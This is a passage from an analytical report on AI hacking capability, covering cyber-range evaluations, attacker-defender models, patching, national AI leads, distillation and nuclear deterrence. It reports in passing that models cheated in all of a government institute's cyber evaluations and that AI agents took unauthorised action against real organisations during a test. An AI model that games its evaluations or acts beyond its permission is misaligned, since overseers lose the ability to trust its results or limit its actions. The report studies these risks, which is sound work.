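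Both benchmarks give the model the flaw's location, so they don't measure how well it can find one. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations published. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, just as Glasswing began. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so part of the rise may have come from organisations searching harder, which would find more flaws with any tool.

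The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This suggests that much of the spike came from searching code that nobody had searched properly before.

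Mythos Preview seems to raise fewer false alarms, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. Fewer false alarms can matter as much as finding more flaws. A team that can check ten reports a day confirms one real flaw a day if nine of the reports are false, and five if only five are false.

### From a small network to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next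 best model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks and also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route.

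| Tested | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Published December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
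| Published December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Published December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. This doesn't prove that it would always succeed, but a model with a success rate below about 78 per cent would have had less than a one in twenty chance of the same result.

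The models received a goal and no other guidance. They formed theories about how the network worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took just over five hours and cost about $50.

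Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network was small, with no real users, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details. The error can't fully explain their success, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same simulated network.

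The most important difference is that no person or AI was watching the network for intruders or trying to throw them out, though it ran automatic protection software. On a watched network, defenders would have 15 hours to notice an attack that took that long. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. On avoiding detection it scored 52 per cent, against 51 for the older model. Irregular found that the model's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets.

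Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, and he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies without human help.

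OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model met this definition. Zero Energy is a hardened target in AISI's sense, but Irregular's fully hardened targets withstood attack. Whether Astra meets the definition therefore depends partly on how much protection a target needs to count as hardened.

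The low price may matter more than the ability to beat the best-defended networks. At $168 each, $1 million would buy almost 6,000 attempts. If only one in a hundred worked on real networks, that would be about 60 break-ins at roughly $17,000 each. Most small firms, schools and town councils have been fairly safe because a skilled criminal's time was worth more than anything they had to steal. At these prices many of them would be worth attacking, if criminals could get a comparable model without its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

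### How quickly the skill is growing

AISI also measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it thought this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

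A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold. Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models against ten security professionals, put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI used results from METR, a research non-profit, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software work.

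The trend is imprecise. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the full extent of the model's horizon. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) so that it can compare old and new models, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million. In July 2026 AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The true pace could therefore be faster or slower than 4.7 months, but every estimate since 2024 is in months rather than years.

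### When both sides look for the same flaws

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, it isn't obvious who gains. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), written before language models could hack, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled what happens as both sides invest more. For both ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws, they found that extra investment helps the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot.

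Two facts determine whom AI favours in hacking, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). The defender has to find every flaw in a program, because an attacker can use any that the defender misses. But a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who keeps looking will eventually find them all.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share *s* of them, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers find 100*s* flaws and defenders miss a share 1 − *s* of those, which leaves 100*s*(1 − *s*) open to attack.

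| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Of these, repaired by defenders | Still open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 |

Both sides have equally good tools in every row of the table, but the same improvement helps attackers in the top half and defenders in the bottom half. Tools must improve a great deal before defenders are reasonably safe, because an attacker may need only one open flaw. Even when both sides find 99 per cent of flaws, the chance that at least one remains open to attack is about 63 per cent.

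Before AI, attackers and defenders probably each found only a small share of the flaws in software. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model of the market for flaws that the security researcher Katie Moussouris worked on. The model put the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders found at 9 per cent for young software and 0.8 per cent for mature software. In the made-up case, the overlap equals the share that each side finds. With shares this low, better tools for everyone should at first have helped attackers.

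The gap between attackers' and defenders' tools matters more than their average level. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side searches independently. If attackers find 90 per cent and defenders 10, attackers will have found 81 flaws that defenders missed. If the shares are reversed, attackers will have found only one. This is the main argument for giving defenders a new model first.

The assumption that each side searches independently may also be too pessimistic about defenders' chances. Timothée Chauvin, who worked with Epoch AI on its review, points out that attackers and defenders who search the same code with the same model will probably find many of the same flaws. If they found exactly the same ones, defenders could fix every flaw the attackers knew about, even if each side had found only half of those in the code. But attackers can look for places that defenders' tools tend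 to miss, as they already do with older automatic testing tools.

Real software also keeps changing, and each new version can add flaws. A program therefore stays at the bottom of the table only if its developers search new code for flaws before they release it. They have an advantage at that point, because attackers can't use a flaw in a program that nobody is running yet.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. It found no statistically significant difference between the agents' success at breaking in and at defending, when a defence counted only if it also kept the service running. This weakens the claim that AI must favour attackers, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equal. A small difference could easily go undetected in a limited number of contests, and the agents were much weaker than those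 of late 2026.

### When patches arrive late

After defenders find a flaw, the software's maker publishes a repair, called a patch, and every user has to install it. Attackers can then find where the flaw was by comparing the old code with the new. The table leaves this out by assuming that a flaw disappears as soon as defenders find it.

If users have installed a share *p* of the patches, attackers can use the flaws that only they found, plus every published flaw that users haven't patched. The total is 100[s(1 − s) + s(1 − p)].

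| Share each side finds | Open if users install every patch | If they install 90% | If they install half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 54 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

An organisation that installs half its patches is much worse off when attackers and defenders both find 99 per cent of the flaws than when both find 10 per cent, while one that patches quickly is better off. So AI could widen the gap between well-run and badly run organisations even if it gave neither attackers nor defenders an overall advantage.

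The time a patch takes matters as much as the share installed. On average, the number of flaws open at once equals the number that arrive each week multiplied by the number of weeks each stays open. If five arrive each week and an organisation takes six weeks to repair each one, 30 are open at once. If AI raises the arrivals to 20 a week, 120 are open, and the organisation would have to cut its repair time to a week and a half to get back to 30. In the more detailed model in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of open flaws also rises substantially when AI makes attackers four times as fast and defenders work at their old speed.

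Chauvin uses this kind of reasoning to predict that finding flaws will eventually favour defenders, after a rough 2026 and 2027. He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, has already found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the programs it has searched, so he expects no later model to find as many old ones. But makers of industrial equipment and household devices rarely update them, and some older ones can't accept updates at all. Companies also delay patches because a bad one can halt their operations. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

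Chauvin is less hopeful about the other stages. He thinks exploit writing mostly helps attackers, though it also shows defenders which flaws are real and urgent. In 2025, software makers and researchers published about 4,000 flaws that they rated critical, while the US cyber agency added only about 240 flaws to its list of those under active attack. Chauvin thinks most of that gap exists because attackers don't have time to use the rest, and AI could remove that limit. He also expects AI intrusions into live networks to remain a problem long after old flaws have become scarce, because defenders can't eliminate them by fixing code.

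The 70 to 80 per cent figure is a guess, and the forecast depends heavily on it. If both sides independently found 75 per cent of flaws, attackers could still exploit 19 of every 100 even if defenders patched every flaw they found. That is about twice as many as if both sides found 10 per cent. Chauvin's optimism is therefore justified only if defenders search earlier or better than attackers, or if the two sides find mostly the same flaws.

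### Glasswing, PHP and the proofs

The Glasswing programme tests whether giving defenders a head start works. Participants got Mythos Preview before any attacker could buy access, and some reported strong results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said models of this class did a year's security testing in under three weeks. Both companies had reasons to be positive about a programme they had joined, and curl's results were much more modest.

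The head start helps users only if they receive and install the patches, and the sharp rise in published flaws also gave everybody else many more to install. Nobody has published a count of the break-ins Glasswing prevented or the unpatched flaws it exposed. Epoch AI noted in June that GPT-5.5's launch hadn't led to a cyber catastrophe, although it was more widely available than Mythos Preview and nearly as good at some hacking tests.

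Defenders can get some of the same benefit cheaply. AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. For under £150, one of them found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The PHP case in October 2026 was a test of patching. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency repairs for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write exploits before websites could install the repairs. TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, limited access to their sites for a time.

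By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK. Defenders did well, finding the flaws first and reacting quickly, though large organisations had to restrict their own services to stay safe. Five days is a short time to judge by, and a quiet intruder might go unnoticed for months. PHP's maintainers and the biggest websites are also better at handling emergencies than most organisations, and a small business with an old website may never have heard about the flaws.

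The proofs that Anthropic announced the next day defend software in a different way. In *formal verification*, somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks every step. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, so an AI can write it. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow, and verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem said that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and that in some cases it had to fix bugs first.

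In the made-up case, a proof takes defenders to 100 per cent for one kind of flaw without any searching. Better AI doesn't help attackers there, because no flaws of that kind are left to find. But the guarantees are narrow. One, for example, guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. A proof also can't stop an employee from giving away a password, and an organisation that never updates its software will keep running the old, unproven version. If Claude or its successors can prove properties of whole products, the long-run case for defenders will become much stronger. A set of 123 libraries shows that the cost of proofs has fallen a lot, but it covers a tiny part of the software in use.

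Evidence about the internet as a whole is mixed. Aspen Digital looked for a fall in threats, flaws and damage, and thinks defenders may finally be gaining ground, especially in software security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more. It notes that defenders in critical industries need reliable tools but lack standard ways to check AI ones, while attackers can tolerate tools that often fail. It also warns that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection. As mentioned in the discussion of war, RAND's researchers expect AI to help defenders of military networks in the long run.

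### Whether break-ins win anything

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations rarely deliver strategic results, however skilled the hackers are. This is because a bomb can destroy a power station from outside, while a hacker has to get into the station's systems, stay hidden and make them malfunction. The owner can end the operation by discovering it.

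Maschmeyer thinks attackers therefore usually have to trade off speed, intensity and control against one another. Hackers who hurry learn less about the system, so they are more likely to make a mistake or get caught. Hackers who aim for a large effect need more time and run a greater risk of it spreading to places they didn't intend.

He tested this on five major Russian operations against Ukraine and found that the trade-off had limited all of them. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but only for a few hours. A more sophisticated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread quickly and did billions of dollars' worth of damage, but much of it fell on companies outside Ukraine, including some in Russia. None of these attacks changed the course of the conflict. Weisiger likewise observes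 that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine.

AI has clearly changed the first of Maschmeyer's three limits, speed. The attack on Zero Energy took AI a median of 15 hours and would probably have taken a human team far longer, and one attacker can run many copies at once. AI may also have changed intensity, since a state that once had enough experts to attack ten organisations could now attack a thousand on the same day. A thousand runs at $168 each would cost only $168,000.

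There is less reason to think that AI improves attackers' control, and it might reduce it. During a routine hacking test at AISI, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. A government that wanted to switch off one port's computers for one night would have to worry that its agents might enter other systems. AI also hasn't become noticeably better at staying hidden, if Irregular's almost unchanged scores for avoiding detection are typical.

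Attackers are using AI. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The NCSC said that the attacks exploited old weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, as IBTimes UK reports in *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Similarly, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their aims.

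The most prominent victim was Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. An attack disrupted some of its online services in late November, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have made it possible. Some services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. But the department kept paying benefits and pensions as normal and had found no evidence that anyone had lost data. Investigators hadn't finished their work or identified the attackers, so the purpose of the attack is unclear.

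That is a serious nuisance, but it fits easily with Maschmeyer's argument. An attack that stopped pension payments for three months would be harder for him to explain, and so would one that disabled an enemy's air defences without help from bombs. In the Iran war, American cyberattacks weakened Iran's defences and command systems while aircraft and missiles did the destruction. Hacking made an existing force more effective, which his argument readily allows.

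His evidence comes from human hackers, who were few and had to choose their targets carefully. We can't infer much from it about thousands of competent AI agents attacking at once, when their targets share the same suppliers and the same few repair specialists. Those specialists could help ten firms that lost their computers in the same week, but not a thousand. No attempt at an attack on that scale was publicly known by early December 2026, but a government that had prepared one would keep it secret until it was needed.

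## How long a lead lasts and what rivals can do about it

A government with a thousand capable hacking agents would have an advantage only until its rivals had similar agents or had fixed the flaws those agents exploit. A fund with a better trading model or an army with faster planning software would face the same limit. In 2026, the companies chasing the best AI models were usually about four to eight months behind, although the estimate depends a good deal on what the tests measure.

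### Gaps between companies and countries

The leading American companies' models are very close in capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model and estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model on 5 February 2026, scoring 155.3 and 155.9 respectively, and Google released one two weeks later that scored 156.6. The 1.3-point spread equals about five weeks of progress at that rate and is well within the margin of error.

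China is further behind. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026.

These gaps test Anthropic's prediction to investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. So far the prediction looks wrong. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older than itself. Through most of 2025, the gap in hacking was six to ten months. Open models also used to take longer to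 catch up overall. They did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release, but DeepSeek matched GPT-4o within about seven months, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, trailed the best American models at hacking, although some people thought it had closed the gap altogether. It ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a popular leaderboard and cost 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives its results on the ExploitBench test. The best American models took full control of the browser software using about 20 of the test's 41 flaws, and Kimi K3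 never did.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3 on two general indexes. It was about six weeks behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives a lot of weight to short coding jobs and office-style tasks, and about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which takes more account of how hard each test is.

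| Who is behind | Measured by | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behind one another, February 2026 | Epoch AI | About five weeks or less |
| Kimi K3 behind US models, July 2026 | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 behind US models, July 2026 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
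| Open-weight models behind closed ones at hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 behind US models, spring 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Someone who wants to use a lead needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which can be longer. The analyst scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027. That is a gap of 11 months, which the analyst thought was probably too short.

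Newer figures conflict on whether the gap between US and Chinese models is narrowing or widening. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind on one set of tests, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese model scored 47, though Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse. A single release can change the estimated gap by months, so the long-run average is a better guide than the latest figure.

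### What six months is worth

AISI's estimate that the length of hacking task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months allows a rough conversion from time into ability. A lead of *m* months is worth a factor of 2<sup>*m*/4.7</sup>:

- four months: 1.8
- six months: 2.4
- nine months: 3.8
- fourteen months: 7.9

The effect of a factor of 2.4 depends on how long the job is. Suppose the rival's model can finish a one-hour job 80 per cent of the time and the leader's can finish a 2.4-hour job equally often, and that each model's chance of making a fatal mistake stays the same from hour to hour.

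| Length of job | Rival succeeds | Leader succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 91% |
| 10 hours | 11% | 39% |
| 30 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

The lead makes little difference on short jobs but a very large one on jobs too long for either model to do reliably. The rival can make up some of the difference by trying more often. Five attempts at the ten-hour job give it a 43 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, slightly better than the leader's chance with a single attempt.

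This suggests that the lead matters most in hacking. Long attacks require reliability, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes Kimi K3's weakness less to missing knowledge than to trouble keeping a long operation on track. On AISI's small practice network, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed one attempt out of ten, while the best American models completed six or seven. An attacker can easily try again on an unwatched network, but on a watched one the first failure may alert the defenders. A six-month lead could therefore decide whether a particular well-guarded network falls. For the lead to be decisive in Bostrom's sense, its holder would also have to turn such break-ins into permanent control within those six months, and no past cyber operation has come close to that.

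A larger edge in trading would raise profits sharply, but there is little evidence that more capable AI provides one. In the square-root model of price impact, the profit from a fund's best trade grows with the cube of its edge, so an edge 2.4 times as large would earn about 14 times as much, or roughly $41,000 instead of $2,960. But nobody has shown that a model that can work for longer has a larger edge, and in the tests so far, stronger models barely traded better than weaker ones. Even a fund that did earn 14 times as much would gain wealth without gaining control over anything.

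The same factor gives the smallest return in war. If AI made every unit in an air force 2.4 times as effective, which is a generous estimate of the effect of longer task lengths, then under Lanchester's square law an enemy could cancel the gain by fielding 55 per cent more units. If the AI only helped with planning, a force that already had more targets than it could hit would gain no extra strikes. The exception would be a campaign containing one of the traps that Pruet and colleagues describe, where seeing one step further changes the result.

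### How rivals catch up

Followers have an easier job than leaders, because they know what is possible and roughly how the leader did it. In Kokotajlo's model, the leader's advantage depends heavily on what share of its ideas is public, and AI companies and universities still publish a great deal. Followers can also obtain things the leader did not mean to share.

*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Distillation is far cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. Several leading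 Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

A model copied by distillation may be weaker than its test scores suggest. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do well on common tasks and on anything that resembles a test, but badly on unusual tasks. Kimi K3 came close to the best models on popular tests but failed completely at writing full exploits, which fits this argument. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot had trained it for coding and not for hacking. Either way, an opponent in a war or a cyberattack will mostly present unusual tasks, so a country relying on a distilled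 model may be further behind than it thinks.

Theft would close the gap more completely, because the thief gets the trained model itself. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand the best-funded state attackers. It places the AI companies at level two or three and calls it very unlikely that a few months' work would get them to four or five. If that is right, no lead over a determined great power is safe. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on. A country that could run only a tenth as many copies would have a tenth as many AI planners and hackers, though each would be just as good.

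### What could stretch a lead

A company can lengthen its lead by keeping its best model to itself, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then only selected organisations could use it. The analyst scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 seemed to catch up partly because American companies were holding back stronger models. Outsiders who compare released models may therefore underestimate how far ahead the leader is.

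Governments can try to slow the follower down. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have got round this by renting computers elsewhere in Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on such rentals, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American companies have also improved their defences against distillation and hide more of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks China's gains cast doubt on the usefulness of the chip restrictions, partly because its researchers have become good at adapting models to Chinese hardware. The restrictions could still matter if they greatly reduce how many copies of a model China can run, even if they have little effect on the quality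 of its best model.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI that does AI research is the most important possible source of a longer lead. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that such AI had not yet made a significant difference to the company's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

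METR came to a different conclusion about Anthropic after spending 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report, so readers cannot check it themselves.

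Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

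Google DeepMind and METR could both be right, because they studied different companies. The evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic also depends heavily on three models that the public has never seen. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace changed just once, with a jump at Mythos. Google's leaders sounded less cautious than its report. In *2027*, a personal blog, therandomarchivist quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that month that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors to expect further acceleration. Forecasts that rest on one estimate with a range from 1.3 to 3 could easily move back.

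A speed-up lengthens a lead only if the follower doesn't get it too. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and AI doubles its pace but not its rival's. A year later, the lead is 18 months of progress at the old pace, which at AISI's rate is a factor of about 14 in task length. If AI doubles the rival's pace as well, the rival needs only three months to cover the original six-month gap, which is the shrinking lead that Kokotajlo described. Followers can buy access to the leader's public models and use open-weight models, so they will probably get part of the speed-up. They probably won't get all of it, because they can't use the leader's unreleased models and often have fewer chips.

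There are some signs of a widening gap. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's index were rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 14. But Anthropic's figure includes an estimated score for Mythos Preview, and it drops to 18 without that model.

### The nuclear second strike

Even a lead of several years might not let a country dictate terms to a rival with nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers try to keep enough of their weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the attacker afterwards. This ability is called a *second strike*, and while both sides have it, neither can gain by attacking first. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that a decisive advantage would have to remove one of the conditions that make a second strike a deterrent. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough weapons must survive to carry it out, and the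 attacker must care about the damage. An attacker that values its own cities would need AI that could find the weapons, cut them off from their commanders or shoot them down.

Nuclear missile submarines hide in the ocean, and many land-based missiles are on trucks that move around. Weisiger thinks hiding nuclear weapons will remain easier than finding them. In 2017, before language models, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued the opposite. They thought accurate missiles had largely defeated hardened silos and better sensors were making concealment less effective. Iran reportedly still had mobile launchers after weeks of American bombing, which is some evidence for Weisiger's view, and submarines are even harder to find.

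*Cutting off their commanders.* An attacker might kill a country's leaders or disable the networks that carry their orders. Weisiger points out that no AI can reliably get into a system with no outside connections. Governments can also prepare for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. *Against racing to AGI* takes the danger more seriously, warning that fast autonomous weapons might knock out command systems before anybody could react.

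Aschenbrenner thinks mass-produced interceptors could shoot down a rival's missiles, but specialists have been much less hopeful about present technology. An American Physical Society study group concluded in 2022 that American defences were unlikely to become reliable within 15 years, even against the small number of missiles North Korea could launch.

The three methods work better together than any one does alone. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. The attacker would still have a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one. If the attacker's defences also stopped 90 per cent of the missiles launched in response, its chance of losing a city would fall to just under 10 per cent. If it had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and its defences stopped 99 per cent of missiles,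 that chance would be about 0.1 per cent. An AI that greatly improved both the strike and the defences could therefore reduce the attacker's risk quite quickly.

But those percentages assume that each strike on a launcher and each interception succeeds or fails independently. A single mistake about how the enemy hides its launchers, or what its decoys look like, could let dozens of missiles through, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation to find such mistakes. A government would have to risk its largest cities on a system that had never been used. This seems to be the strongest reason to expect nuclear deterrence to outlast an AI lead of a few years, although deterrence protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does.

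Deterrence could also become more dangerous without failing. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a country might merely believe its rival can find its weapons. It would then have a reason to keep them ready to launch at short notice and to treat doubtful warnings as real.

### Sabotage

A country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could attack the rival's AI project first. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could reshape world affairs on its own terms. To prevent this, they say, rivals would hack its AI projects, which are easy to damage, or bomb the data centres if hacking failed. Every government can foresee this, so none should expect an attempt at dominance to succeed. They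 call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction.

There is fairly good evidence that AI projects are easy to damage. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists what an enemy could attack or withhold: chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people. An attacker would look for whichever takes longest to replace. A country with plenty of chips gains nothing from them while it waits for a new power supply. Iran has already attacked data centres in the Gulf with drones, which shows that states will target them in a war.

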